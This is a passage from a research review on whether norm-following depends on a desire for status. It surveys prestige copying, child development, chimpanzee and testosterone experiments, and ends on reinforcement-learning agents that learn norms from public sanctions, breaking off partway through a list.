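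People don't always abandon prestige cues when they have better information. In an experiment on designing virtual arrowheads, players saw made-up figures for how long others had looked at each design. When the researchers later showed them the actual scores too, players used both about equally. They may have got used to the viewing times, having relied on them for two rounds.

The majority can also be a better guide than an admired person. Suppose five people judge independently whether a plant is safe to eat, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority will be right about 84% of the time, so a learner should follow it over an admired herbalist who is right 80% of the time, but not over one who is right 90% of the time. People who have just moved to a new place have particular reason to copy the majority, because the residents have found out what works there. The review reports that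 people conform mainly in this situation, and much less when conditions have changed for everybody.

People learn many norms without copying prestigious people or the majority. Fijian women learn which foods to avoid during pregnancy and breastfeeding mainly from mothers, grandmothers and mothers-in-law. Almost a quarter said they had also learned from a local "wise woman". Relatives are easy to approach, so a girl can learn most of what she needs at home and go to an expert later.

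### Copying as a bid for approval

No published study seems to have measured both how much people want prestige and how readily they copy those who have it. Jiménez and Mesoudi list 11 predictions from earlier work and 11 of their own, and none concerns the learner's own wish for prestige. The quiz would be a convenient place to start because players varied widely in how much they copied, with 68 never copying anyone and one copying on 96 questions. Researchers could ask players beforehand how much they want others' respect. If copying prestigious people depends on wanting respect, players who want little of it should use the copying record less, even when using it would earn them money. In public the result might be the reverse, because people who want respect avoid asking for help.

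Without such a study, a defender of the status theory can say that people copy an idol to court her or to gain some of her standing by association. Some evidence fits this view. People say they would like prestigious people as neighbours, business partners and spouses, which suggests that they want more than to learn from them. Jiménez and Mesoudi point out that people may seek the company of the prestigious to gain allies. In one experiment, art experts, but not laypeople, liked portraits more when told they belonged to a famous New York museum, partly because they admired the artists more. The experts may have been protecting their reputations for taste, but the museum's choice is also some evidence of quality.

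Other cases fit this objection poorly. After Angelina Jolie wrote in the *New York Times* about having a double mastectomy because of a genetic risk of cancer, thousands of women in several countries sought genetic screening. They can hardly have expected her to notice, and few would have sought such a test to look glamorous. But her article also told them about the test, and some would have acted on that information whoever had written it.

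What people copy doesn't show whether they want to be admired. Someone who wears the same apron as a famous chef may want her approval, or may be trying to learn without knowing which of her habits make the food good. Varying who finds out would be more informative. Suppose amateur cooks could use either the chef's method or a stranger's. If more of them chose the chef's method when she would hear about it, they would be seeking her approval. If more chose it when other cooks would hear about it, they would be seeking those cooks' good opinion or some of the chef's standing. Those who chose it when nobody would know might just be learning.

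A cook who copies a chef's method in private might also be imagining her approval, as Byrnes's Approval Reward would allow. Evidence about how well the method works could rule this out. If a stranger's method won a long series of blind tastings, a cook who had only wanted to make better food would switch to it. One who kept using the chef's method would want something else from her, though it might still be her approval and not admiration from anyone else.

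## When children enforce norms, feel pride and notice rank

It is hard to separate the motives of an adult who copies a famous chef, because she has had decades to learn what earns respect. A two-year-old has had much less time, so it matters whether children enjoy their own successes and object to broken rules before they care about rank. Developmental psychologists have estimated when each begins, mostly by testing small groups of children of different ages.

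### Noticing who wins

Babies seem to understand something about dominance before their first birthday. In *Big and Mighty*, Thomsen, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2011) showed infants a large and a small character blocking each other's way across a platform. Infants tend to look longer at unexpected events. Those aged 10 to 13 months looked longer when the large character gave way than when the small one did, so they had apparently expected the large one to get past. Eight-month-olds showed no such expectation, and according to a European Commission summary, nine-month-olds had only some understanding.

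Infants also take account of allies. In *Infants infer third-party social dominance relationships based on visual access*, infants of 9 to 12 months expected a character to win if only its own allies could see the conflict. If no allies on either side could see it, they expected neither character to win, even when one had more allies. *Infants' representation of social hierarchies in absence of physical dominance* cites research in which three-year-olds worked out people's rank from their age, resources and power to make decisions. Four- and five-year-olds could work it out from who imitated whom, a cue closer to prestige.

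A child could recognise rank without wanting it. A baby who expects big people to get their way may only be learning when to yield. To show that children want rank, researchers have to look at what children try to get for themselves.

UC Irvine's *Babies prefer those who defer in conflicts, toddlers pick winners* (2019) reports that infants prefer a puppet that gives way over one that gets its way, and that this preference seems to reverse between 16 and 21 months. Of 23 toddlers aged 21 to 31 months, 20 chose the winner. If toddlers chose at random, at least 20 would pick the winner in about one in 4,000 experiments. But when the winner had knocked its rival out of the way, 18 of 22 toddlers reached for the rival.

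These toddlers were choosing between other individuals. They may like winners because winners can help them, much as the learners in Henrich and Gil-White's theory like experts. A toddler who wanted to win might prefer winners too, or might see them as rivals. *Children and Adults Use Physical Size and Numerical Alliances in Third-Party Judgments* notes that even toddlers form hierarchies among themselves, but that doesn't show that they want status. Children who only want a tricycle, and who learn which playmates usually get it, will also end up in a fairly stable order.

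### Pleasure in success and pleasure in winning

*Self-Evaluation in Young Children* (Stipek, Recchia and McClintic, 1992) reports the best evidence on whether early pride needs comparison, from children aged one to five. Children over 21 months, but not younger ones, were more likely to look up at the experimenter after producing a result themselves than after the experimenter had produced it. The older children also called their mothers' attention to their achievements more often. In another study, two- to five-year-olds smiled when they succeeded at a task and tended to look away from the experimenter when they failed. Praise only modestly increased their pleasure in succeeding.

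The researchers then gave children a competitive task. Those under 33 months did not understand winning and losing, and the outcome did not affect how they felt about the task. Older children enjoyed finishing more if they had won. Two-year-olds can therefore enjoy success for some months before winning adds to their pleasure, which supports the idea that mastery pride does not need comparison. The finding is weaker evidence that pride can exist without any concern for others' opinions, because these two-year-olds were already looking to see how an adult would react.

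Some of the smiling may not have been pride. Stipek and her co-authors propose that very young children enjoy making things happen, without judging themselves. Before the age of two, they begin to anticipate adults' reactions, seeking approval for their successes and trying to avoid disapproval for their failures. They come to judge their own performance independently of what they expect adults to think only gradually. If this account is right, early pride grows out of sensitivity to approval, and explaining it doesn't require a status drive.

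BYU News' *Kid swagger* describes a contest that seems to conflict with the 33-month threshold. Preschoolers tried to beat the supposed world's fastest builder of block towers, and the researchers had decided in advance who would win. Even the two-year-old winners held their heads high, puffed out their chests and put their hands on their hips. But some two-year-olds are older than 33 months, and the winners may have been proud of the tower they built rather than of winning. The losers stayed cheerful, as expected if they cared little about rank, but they may also have seen no shame in losing to a world champion.

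In *Self-evaluations and intergroup attitudes in children aged three to nine* (1992), researchers randomly assigned 128 children to supposedly fast or slow teams. Three-year-olds were already sensitive to how their team compared with the other, but five-year-olds thought very highly of themselves whichever team they were in. *The Effects of Mastery and Competitive Conditions on Self‐Assessment at Different Ages* reports that five-year-olds overrated their copies of a drawing when they were competing, but when they were only trying to match the original, they judged their copies as accurately as ten-year-olds did. Perhaps wanting to win made the competing children see their drawings as better than they were, or perhaps they didn't yet know how to compare one child's drawing with another's.

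Even at school, comparison with others doesn't seem to replace other standards. In *Emotional responses to objective and normative performance feedback*, Stipek (1987) told children from kindergarten to fourth grade how many errors they had made and whether they had done better or worse than others their age. The children then rated several feelings, including pride and embarrassment, and both kinds of information affected most of the ratings.

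### Pride and embarrassment in company

*Putting the Social in Emotions* (Riddell, Nikolić and Kret, 2025) summarises a theory, associated with the psychologist Michael Lewis, that children can feel embarrassment and pride from about the age of three, once they can reflect on themselves and understand their culture's rules and standards. *Self-concept development in the toddler years* (Stipek, Gralinski and Kopp, 1990) gives some support for this order. The study asked the mothers of 123 toddlers which of 25 behaviours their children showed. The answers suggested that toddlers first recognise themselves, then describe themselves, and later react emotionally to having done wrong. However, mothers may mistake a child's fear of a scolding for remorse.

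Riddell and colleagues tested whether embarrassment and pride need an audience. They filmed young children, older children and adults singing a song, then solving a puzzle and being complimented on it. Participants later watched both films, either alone or with two researchers in the room. With the researchers present, they were more embarrassed by their singing and blushed more. Their pride in the puzzle did not depend on whether the researchers were there. The youngest children did not rate their own feelings, so blushing is the main evidence of their embarrassment.

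The result suggests that pride is less tied to an audience than embarrassment is, even at four. But the film showed somebody praising the participant, and people who watched it alone knew that cameras were recording their faces, so nobody felt pride in complete privacy. By contrast, in an earlier study by Holodynski, which Riddell and colleagues cite, children aged three to seven showed pride and shame only when they were with other people. They might still have felt both emotions alone without showing them, since displaying pride is of little use when nobody is there to see it.

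### Correcting a puppet

Children start to object when others break rules at about the age they start to enjoy winning, or a little earlier. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) taught two- and three-year-olds invented games. In one, called "daxing", the experimenter used a bat to push a block across a board into a gutter. She also tilted the board so that the block slid in, but treated this as a mistake. Then a puppet called Max said he was going to dax, and tilted the board. In a control version, the experimenter presented both actions as equally good, and Max said only that he was going to show the child something.

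The three-year-olds often corrected Max when he was supposed to be daxing, but seldom at other times. Many told him that the game didn't go like that. Two-year-olds also objected more when he was supposed to be daxing, but they generally gave instructions such as "Take the stick!" and didn't refer to a right way of playing. In a further study, three-year-olds learned a game that used building blocks, and Max then used the blocks to build something. The children protested more when he had said he would join the game than when he had said he would rather build, so they seem to have understood that the rules apply only to people who are playing.

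This is unusually clear evidence that children care about norms as such. Max's mistake harmed no one, and the rule was arbitrary. He did exactly the same thing in both versions, so the children can't just have disliked watching a board tilt. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) conclude that children of two or three already treat such rules as binding on anyone who plays.

The children's motives are less clear. A girl might correct Max to please the adult who taught her the game, or because she enjoys knowing better than he does. Children who corrected Max more during the warm-up, when he merely forgot something he needed for a task, also protested more about the games (r = 0.46). Rakoczy and colleagues attribute this to differences in how willing children are to speak up, but it could also arise because some children like being right more than others do.

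Other researchers question how much such protests reveal about children's understanding of norms. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) examine this question in *Young children's protest*. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game are not social norms. A child who objects that tilting the board isn't daxing may be doing something closer to correcting someone who calls a cat a dog. If so, the experiments would show that children insist on agreed meanings, but would reveal little about whether they think people ought to share or keep quiet in a library.

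### Agreeing with peers in public

Haun and Tomasello, in *Conformity to Peer Pressure in Preschool Children*, adapted Asch's experiment for four-year-olds. In each group of four, every child had a picture book about animal families and thought all the books were the same, but one child's book was slightly different. Morton (2011) reports in *Pre-school children bow to peer pressure, study finds* that 18 of the 24 children with the different book agreed at least once with an answer that their own book showed to be wrong.

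In a follow-up, 12 of 18 children conformed when they answered aloud, but only 8 did when they pointed silently, according to Medical Xpress' *Peer pressure in preschool children* (2011). Haun and Tomasello conclude that children changed what they said and not what they believed. But the difference is only four children, and those who conformed silently may have trusted their classmates. Similarly, in a study by Corriveau and Harris described in *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children*, children wrongly agreed with adults about which line was longest, but relied on their own eyes when they needed the longest one to build a bridge for a toy rabbit.

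The same paper cites an experiment in which 85% of children aged three to five went along with three classmates, compared with 42% of those aged six to eight. Children generally become more concerned about their reputation over these years, so if that were their main reason for conforming, one would expect the older children to conform more. Younger children may just be less sure of what they see.

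Researchers at Duke University invited 104 children aged three and a half to help set up a pretend tea party, according to Neuroscience News' *Sometimes, Even 3-Year-Olds Just Want to Fit In With the Group*. They concluded that children this age follow the group more than they defer to authority, The Sector's *Fitting in with the group is an important component of behaviour* reports. If so, the motive would be a wish to belong or to do things properly, neither of which involves trying to outrank anyone.

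### Behaving better when watched

Sensitivity to an audience appears well before the age of five. In Sara Valencia Botto's thesis, *Infant's Emerging Sensitivity to Others' Evaluation*, an experimenter showed 20-month-olds that a remote control could make a toy do two things, and reacted well to one and badly to the other. When she was paying attention, the infants more often chose the result she liked. They did this whether or not they could recognise themselves in a mirror, a common test of self-awareness. Botto's published study, from 2018, included 144 children aged 14 to 24 months, according to the magazine Tes. The infants may have wanted the experimenter's good opinion or only wanted to keep her cheerful, but they were not competing with anyone.

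By five, an audience affects whether children follow moral rules. Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012), in *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, gave children a sheet to fill with stickers but one sticker too few. To finish, children had to take a sticker meant for the next child, which they did 24% of the time when alone and 4% when another child was watching. Others received a spare sticker, which they could keep or leave for the next child, who needed it. They left it 11% of the time when alone and 28% when watched, but this difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07, one-tailed).

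Engelmann and colleagues used a child as the observer so that fear of punishment would be unlikely. But the observers were on average a year older than the children they watched and went to the same day-care centre. An older child can report a theft to a teacher, and five-year-olds may care more about what older children think of them.

Concern for reputation doesn't always make children more honest. *The Emergence of Lying for Reputational Concerns in 5-Year-Olds* cites research in which five-year-olds cheated less at a guessing game after hearing that they had a good reputation, even when nobody was watching. Three- to five-year-olds who heard that they had a reputation for being smart lied more. In the paper's own experiment, which *Being honest won't pay* summarises, five-year-olds told another child that they had given away more stickers than they really had. Children can make themselves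 seem clever or generous by breaking a rule, so concern for reputation supports honesty only where honesty is what others admire.

### Chimpanzees and reputation

Chimpanzees compete for rank, and males stage displays that seem meant to impress others. If a drive for rank were enough to produce concern for reputation, chimpanzees should care about their reputations. Engelmann and colleagues gave 14 chimpanzees a rope that moved food either into or out of a low-ranking female's reach. Sometimes a high-ranking male watched. When he was there, the chimpanzees took food away from her 20% of the time and helped her 34% of the time. When he wasn't, they took food away 23% of the time and helped 36% of the time.

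The researchers had thought that chimpanzees might steal more in front of an onlooker to look powerful, but they did not do so either. However, the thief never got to eat the food, so stealing may have been a poor way to impress anyone, and with 14 animals the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Engelmann and colleagues suspect that chimpanzees cannot think about what another animal thinks of them and also care less about it. They also mention cleaner fish, which cooperate more in front of an audience, so an animal can probably adjust to onlookers without a humanlike concern for its reputation.

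Scientific American's *Peer Pressure Starts Early* reports that toddlers and chimpanzees both copied the majority when learning a simple task with a ball. But when *Children Conform to the Behavior of Peers* (Haun, Rekers and Tomasello, 2014) compared children with other great apes, only the children changed their behaviour to match their peers, while the apes kept to what they already knew. This contrast resembles the difference between learning from others and wanting to fit in with them.

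If these results hold, competing for rank is not enough to make an animal conform or protect a reputation for cooperating. They don't show that people could do these things without a status drive. A species that kept norms but did not compete for rank would better support that claim. The results also leave open whether a chimpanzee objects when another breaks a rule but harms no one, as the children did with Max.

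### What the order of appearance can show

The table gives the main findings in order of age.

| Age | Result | Method | Sample | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–13 months | Expected the larger character to prevail | Looking times | 144 infants, some younger | Thomsen and colleagues |
| 20 months | Chose the result an adult liked when she was attentive | Toy with remote control | 51 infants | *Infant's Emerging Sensitivity to Others' Evaluation* |
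| From 2 years | Smiled at success and avoided the experimenter's eye after failure | Tasks with obvious outcomes | Children aged 2–5 | Stipek and colleagues |
| 25–28 months | Objected to a mistake in a game | Puppet breaks an invented rule | 24 children | Rakoczy and colleagues |
| From 33 months | Enjoyed a task more after winning | Competitive task | Children above and below this age | Stipek and colleagues |
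| 35–38 months | Told the puppet how the game should go | Puppet breaks an invented rule | 24 children | Rakoczy and colleagues |
| 3½–5 years | Blushed more in company | Watching a film of their own singing | 71 children | Riddell and colleagues |
| 4 years | Conformed more aloud than silently | Classmates give wrong answers | 18 groups of four | Haun and Tomasello |
| About 5 years | Stole less when watched | Stickers meant for another child | 48 children | Engelmann and colleagues |

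Two-year-olds objected to Max's mistakes and smiled at their own successes several months before winning gave children any extra pleasure, so neither reaction can have grown out of the pleasure of winning. But winning a contest is only one way to gain status. A toddler who shouts for her mother to look at her tower may already want something like admiration, which would count as status on a broad definition.

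The ages also depend heavily on the tests. Interviews had suggested that children don't care about their reputations until they are about eight. Engelmann and colleagues then watched what children did and found signs of this concern at five. *Early Reputation Management* found that three-year-olds were more generous after seeing pictures of eyes, and Botto found signs of the concern in infants under two. The estimated age fell by about six years as researchers stopped asking children to explain themselves, and the estimated age for the desire for rank could fall in the same way.

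The 33-month threshold may well need revising, because the younger children didn't understand what winning the task meant and might have wanted to come first in a contest they could follow. Toddlers of 21 months can evidently follow a conflict over who gets past whom, so researchers could give a toddler a puppet of her own to move along a narrow platform. Her puppet would always get across, but on some trials the way would be clear and on others another puppet would step aside. If she were reliably happier when the other puppet stepped aside, she would be enjoying precedence itself, or perhaps just the other puppet's kindness. A control in which the other puppet helped her without yielding could separate the two.

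Averages for different groups can also hide the order in which any one child develops. If researchers tested the same children every few months, they might find some who corrected other people's mistakes long before showing any interest in coming first. That would be good evidence that enforcing norms doesn't grow out of a desire for rank, provided the test of that desire was as easy to understand as Max's mistake.

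## Hormones, drugs, brain stimulation and brain damage

Researchers could test whether adults need a desire for rank to follow norms by changing one motive and seeing whether the other changes. The age at which children start to care about winning can't answer this question, though it can help show whether norm-following grew out of a desire for rank. If a drug made people indifferent to coming last on a leader board for an afternoon, but they still kept their promises and felt ashamed when they broke one, their norm-following would not depend on a present desire for rank. If another drug made people break promises without shame but compete as hard as ever, the two results together would be a double dissociation. Assigning the drugs at random would make it unlikely that differences in personality or upbringing explained the results.

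The first drug would have to change the wish for rank a good deal. If it lowered this wish by 0.2 standard deviations, and norm-following fell by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of lost interest in rank, norm-following would fall by only 0.06 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* (Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the earlier testosterone experiments that found significant effects on economic choices had between 24 and 118 participants.

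Testosterone is an obvious candidate for a hormone that affects how much people want rank. In animals, testosterone levels are linked to social rank, and men's levels can rise during competitions and after winning them (Nave, Nadler and colleagues, 2018, *Single-dose testosterone administration increases men's preference for status goods*). Researchers can also give it to some volunteers and a placebo to others without either group knowing which they received.

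### Fair offers and who makes them

Many people believe that testosterone makes people selfish and aggressive. A rival hypothesis is that it makes them care more about their social standing, which could lead them to behave well or badly. Eisenegger, Naef and colleagues (2010), in *Prejudice and truth about the effect of testosterone on human bargaining behaviour*, tested both ideas with the ultimatum game, in which a player who offers too little may have her offer rejected. The researchers regard rejection as a social affront. If testosterone makes her selfish, she should offer less, but if it makes her more anxious to protect her status, she should offer more.

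In the experiment, 121 women took either 0.5 mg of testosterone or a placebo under the tongue four hours before playing. Sixty of them made offers, each to three anonymous partners, and could offer 0, 2, 3 or 5 out of 10 units worth one Swiss franc each. The women on testosterone offered 3.90 units on average and those on placebo 3.40 (*p* = 0.031). If the whole difference came from women offering 5 instead of 3, testosterone changed about a quarter of the offers.

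Eisenegger and her co-workers argue that altruism is not the explanation, because women who took testosterone did not reject fewer of the offers they received.

Someone who had come to care more about the other player's earnings should reject less often, because a rejection costs that player money. A wish for status remains a possible explanation, but so does caution. A woman who offers 5 units is almost certain to keep the other 5. If she offers 3, she keeps 7, but only if her partner accepts, so the lower offer earns more on average only if she expects acceptance more than 71% of the time. If testosterone made women slightly more cautious, they would make fairer offers to avoid getting nothing.

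The women couldn't tell what they had taken, but those who believed it was testosterone offered 0.92 units less than those who believed it was the placebo. This group scored no higher on questionnaires measuring dominance, aggression and Machiavellianism, so Eisenegger and colleagues suggest that the belief may have given them an excuse to be greedy. Testosterone raised offers by 0.64 units once the analysis controlled for these beliefs.

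An earlier experiment in men found the opposite. In *Testosterone Administration Decreases Generosity in the Ultimatum Game*, Zak, Kurzban and colleagues (2009) tested the same 25 men on testosterone and on placebo, and found them 27% less generous on testosterone. The sexes may respond differently, but both studies were small, so one or both results could be due to chance.

### Punishment, luxury brands and lost rank

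*Testosterone causes both prosocial and antisocial status-enhancing behaviors in human males* (2016) reports an experiment in which 40 men received an injection of testosterone or a placebo. After accepting or rejecting an ultimatum offer, each man could pay to punish or reward the person who had made it. Men on testosterone were more likely to punish. They were also more likely to reward large offers and gave bigger rewards.

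The title treats both responses as ways of gaining status. They could equally come from stricter reciprocity, which is itself a norm, and the game can't distinguish between these explanations. With about 20 men in each group, the experiment also had a good chance of detecting only very large effects, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

Nave and colleagues describe a general problem with using such games to study status. Money and generosity can both raise a person's standing, so it isn't clear beforehand which a status-seeker should choose. They cite one study in which testosterone increased cooperation and another in which it reduced it, and the researchers in both cases attributed the result to status-seeking.

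To avoid the problem, Nave and colleagues gave 243 men a gel containing either 100 mg of testosterone or none, and about four hours later asked them directly about things that confer status. The men first chose between pairs of clothing brands, such as Calvin Klein and Levi's, that differed much more in social rank than in quality. Those on testosterone preferred the higher-ranking brands slightly more, by 0.18 standard deviations (*p* = 0.04). The paper gives a confidence interval of 0.045 to 0.359, but its test statistic implies a lower end close to zero.

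The men then read advertisements that stressed the status, power or quality of six products, such as a watch. Testosterone made them like the products about 0.28 standard deviations more when the advertisement stressed status, but not when it stressed power or quality. Status here meant respect and admiration, so the result fits a wish for prestige better than a wish to control others. But the men didn't buy anything, and testosterone had a weaker and statistically uncertain effect on what they said they would buy. *The Effect of Testosterone Administration and Digit Ratio (2D:4D) on Implicit Preference* found no effect in 64 men on how much they would pay for status goods or on their automatic attitudes towards them. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because a simple comparison of two groups of 32 would detect an effect of 0.28 standard deviations only about one time in five.

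Testosterone's effect on men's motivation to compete may depend on their rank and whether it can change. *Exogenous testosterone increases status-seeking motivation in men with unstable low social status* (2020) reports an experiment in which repeated contests gave 173 men high or low rank. Testosterone increased low-ranking men's motivation to compete when the ranking could change, and reduced it when the ranking was fixed. It also increased motivation in men whose high rank was secure.

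This resembles Mahadevan's hierometer theory, in which people with little status give way because they are likely to lose. If the result holds, testosterone doesn't simply increase the drive for rank, and researchers using it for that purpose would also have to control what participants thought they could gain. But the researchers also report that personality and two genes altered the effects, and comparing the 173 men by these traits would divide them into small groups.

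### Effort for a charity when someone is watching

*Testosterone eliminates strategic prosocial behavior through impacting choice consistency in healthy males* (Kutlikova, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing approval-sensitivity. In the experiment, 192 men received a gel containing either 150 mg of testosterone or a placebo. Two hours later they played a game in which they had to learn by trial and error which of two symbols paid out 75% of the time and which paid out 25%. They earned money for themselves in some rounds and for a charity in others. Half the men played in private, and the rest played in front of two women who were introduced as charity representatives and could see the men's screens.

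When watched, men on placebo chose the better symbol for the charity more often, relative to their choices for themselves, but men on testosterone did not. Among watched men, testosterone reduced the odds of a correct choice for the charity by 31%. For example, if those on placebo were right 75% of the time, those on testosterone would be right about 67% of the time. Testosterone did not affect how well the men chose for themselves, so it probably had not made them generally careless or slow to learn.

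Kutlikova and colleagues also modeled the choices mathematically. In their model, a player adjusts the value he gives a symbol after each result. For example, with a learning rate of 0.2, a reward counted as 1 raises a value of 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A separate quantity describes how consistently he picks the symbol he values more. Testosterone affected watched men mainly through this consistency. They seem to have learned which symbol was better for the charity but chosen it less reliably.

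The researchers conclude that testosterone made men less submissive to the audience's expectations. Among men who took the placebo, those who placed more value on conformity, security and tradition chose more consistently for the charity when watched. This link was absent in men on testosterone, but the difference between the groups was not quite significant (*p* = 0.069). The main result, that testosterone changed the effect of being watched, is also fragile (*p* = 0.043).

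*Exogenous testosterone increases the audience effect in healthy males* found the opposite.

In this second experiment, 140 men decided whether to accept a personal cost so that a charity would receive money. They accepted more often when someone watched, and testosterone increased this difference. Kutlikova and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two experiments partly to culture, because the men were Chinese students and high status in East Asia goes with self-restraint and concern for others. They also note that these men explicitly chose whether to give, while participants in their own experiment gave only by playing well.

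Both explanations are possible, but they make the status hypothesis very hard to test. If men on testosterone try harder in front of an audience, its supporters can say the men are seeking a good reputation. If the men try less hard, supporters can say they are seeking dominance. To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to find out beforehand what each group of participants thinks will earn respect, and then predict how testosterone will change their behavior.

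### A trial with 1,000 men

Dreber and colleagues ran a far larger trial between 2018 and 2023. They gave 500 men 11 mg of testosterone in a nasal gel, which raises blood levels by 60% to 80%, and gave another 500 a placebo. Half an hour later the men played several games for real money. They also chose whether to be paid for each correct answer in a task or to compete for payment in a tournament, a common measure of willingness to compete. The researchers published their analysis plan after they began collecting data but before they looked at it.

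| Outcome | Expected effect of testosterone | Difference from placebo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer in the ultimatum game, out of $10 | Higher | $0.055 | −0.085 to 0.194 |
| Unfair ultimatum offers rejected | More | 1.5 percentage points | −2.6 to 5.6 |
| Amount sent in the trust game, out of $10 | Lower | $0.078 | −0.235 to 0.392 |
| Share of the tripled money returned | Higher | 0.4 percentage points | −1.5 to 2.2 |
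| Gift in the dictator game, out of $10 | Lower | −$0.037 | −0.296 to 0.223 |
| Men choosing to compete | More | 1.9 percentage points | −4.1 to 7.9 |

None of these differences was significant, and neither were the effects on attitudes to risk and loss. The researchers also tested whether men on testosterone were less put off when giving became more expensive, as they should be if they want to look impressive and an expensive gift is more impressive than a cheap one. The results did not support this prediction.

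Eisenegger and colleagues found a half-unit increase in women's offers, which is well outside the range that this trial's results allow for men. Women might respond differently from men, but another experiment, described by Dreber and colleagues, gave 200 menopausal women testosterone, oestrogen or a placebo for four weeks and also found no effects on economic choices. *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations*, a study of natural hormone levels in about 1,000 young adults, found no relationship between those levels and behaviour in these games.

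The trial doesn't rule out all the effects reported in smaller studies. Its participants had no rank to lose or regain, so it didn't repeat the experiment with contests, and it didn't include status goods or an audience. It also can't detect effects of testosterone in the womb or at puberty. Dreber and colleagues did test whether testosterone made men with dominant personalities more willing to compete, as the smaller studies might suggest, and found no evidence that it did.

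The trial measured a motive related to rank and several kinds of norm-following in the same men. Testosterone changed neither, so the trial did not test whether fairness changes when the desire for rank does, and it is not evidence that the motive and norm-following are separate. It does undermine the argument that testosterone makes people fairer by making them want status, since the men given testosterone became no fairer.

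### How many trials measured both

The table lists the ten testosterone trials by their participants. A result counts as evidence about rank only if the researchers measured it separately from fairness or generosity.

| Participants | Dose | Rank | Norms or approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 women making offers | 0.5 mg under the tongue | Not measured separately | Fairer offers |
| 25 men | Raised testosterone, compared with placebo | Not measured separately | Less generous offers |
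| 40 men | Injection | Not measured separately | More punishment and more reward |
| 243 men | 100 mg gel | Stronger preference for status goods | Not measured |
| 64 men | Single treatment | No effect on status goods | Not measured |
| 173 men | Single treatment | More competition when rank could improve | Not measured |
| 192 men | 150 mg gel | Not measured separately | No extra effort for charity when watched |
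| 140 men | Gel | Not measured separately | Larger increase in giving when watched |
| 110 men | 150 mg gel | No effect on judging others' rank | Not reported |
| 1,000 men | 11 mg nasal gel | No effect on choosing to compete | No effect on fairness, trust or generosity |

Only the last trial measured both, and none of the ten tested whether people would agree with a group's wrong answer, as in Asch's experiment.

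In the trial with 110 men, *How testosterone administration affects social rank perceptions* (Ye, Lei and colleagues, 2026), the men rated photographs of others in dominant, prestigious and neutral poses. Testosterone had no effect on how dominant or prestigious they judged the people to be. In the photographs without a dominant pose, it did seem to weaken the link between liking someone and judging his rank, but the researchers call its role limited. The trial also measured how the men recognised rank, which is different from wanting it. The same men then played a prosocial learning game and a game about bribery, whose results the researchers will report separately. Since experiments of this kind can include several tasks, researchers could add a measure of the wish for status with little extra work.

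The trial by Kutlikova and colleagues comes closest to a single dissociation. Testosterone reduced men's effort for the charity when people were watching, but there was no sign that it made their choices less consistent in private. If that holds up, their private effort did not depend on whatever made them try harder for an audience. But the experiment didn't measure why the audience mattered to them, which could have been because they wanted respect, wanted to be liked or felt nervous.

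### What drugs, stimulation and injuries could add

Drugs other than hormones raise the same problems as testosterone. Kutlikova and colleagues cite evidence that testosterone raises dopamine in a part of the rat brain that processes rewards. A drug that acts on dopamine could make people care more about money, praise and winning. If people on such a drug agreed with others more often, they might be seeking approval, or they might be learning faster from any signal that they were wrong. A simple way to check for such general effects is to let participants earn money for themselves in the same task, as Kutlikova and colleagues did.

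Brain stimulation acts on a smaller target than hormones or drugs do. Researchers apply magnetic pulses or weak electric currents to the scalp to briefly change activity in the nearby cortex, and compare the effects with those of sham stimulation. This can show whether a region contributes to a behaviour, but the same region may contribute to many others. Mahmoodi and colleagues linked the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex to confidence as well as to reciprocity, so if stimulation near there made people conform less, they might just have become less willing to change their minds. Repeating the task with a computer partner would help, because a change that appeared only with human partners would more likely involve social motives.

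Any experiment on norm-following should also include a condition in which nobody can punish the participant, as in the dictator game. If brain stimulation changed how much people shared under threat of punishment but not how much they shared freely, it would have changed their response to the threat and not their commitment to the norm.

Patients with brain damage could also provide a double dissociation, but only if they had ordinary motives before their injuries. Relatives can describe how a patient used to behave, but later events may have affected their memories.

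Small samples are a particular problem here because a dissociation depends on showing that something has *not* changed. With ten patients and ten healthy people, a difference must be at least about 1.3 standard deviations for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Patients could therefore have lost much of their interest in rank and still not differ significantly from the comparison group. It is better to test directly whether each patient's guilt has fallen by more than his interest in rank, using measures of similar difficulty.

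Guilt and rank-seeking may be separate motives even if damage to a single brain region affects both, because the region might do something both motives need, such as working out what other people think. A man who could no longer tell whether his colleagues admired or despised him would stop reacting to either, though he might still want their respect as much as ever. Researchers could check by telling him plainly what his colleagues thought and seeing whether he reacted.

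Comparing people who suffered brain injuries as young children with people injured as adults would help show whether people need a wish for rank to learn norms. If people who lost that wish in infancy still learned to keep promises and felt ashamed of breaking them, the wish is not necessary for learning to do so. If only those injured as adults kept their promises, the wish might be needed to learn the habit, though an early injury could also have harmed learning in general.

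## Artificial agents that learn norms without a status reward

Programmers write an artificial agent's reward function, so they can leave out any reward for status and test whether the agent still learns norms, which nobody can do with a child. If the agent learns, follows and enforces its group's norms, those abilities do not require a status drive in principle. A failure would be much weaker evidence that they do, because the agent might have lacked something else, such as enough practice.

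The agents in these experiments are programs, most of which move around simple computer worlds one step at a time. Many learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which they become more likely to repeat actions that led to reward. These learners begin by acting at random, with no concept of a norm or a punishment.

### Learning what the group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) put 16 agents in a world with 384 berry patches. Agents can replant a patch to grow red, green or blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group eats best if everyone plants the same colour. But half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 for green and 1 for any other. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating while others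 plant.

Agents can zap one another with a beam. A first zap freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second one soon afterwards costs it 10 points. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so the others can see who has been working and for which colour. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Whenever one agent could zap another, a public record stores what the first agent saw and whether it fired.
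2. Each agent uses these records to train its own classifier, a neural network that estimates how likely the group is to zap an agent that looks a certain way.
3. When the agent meets another, the classifier's prediction goes into the network that chooses its actions.
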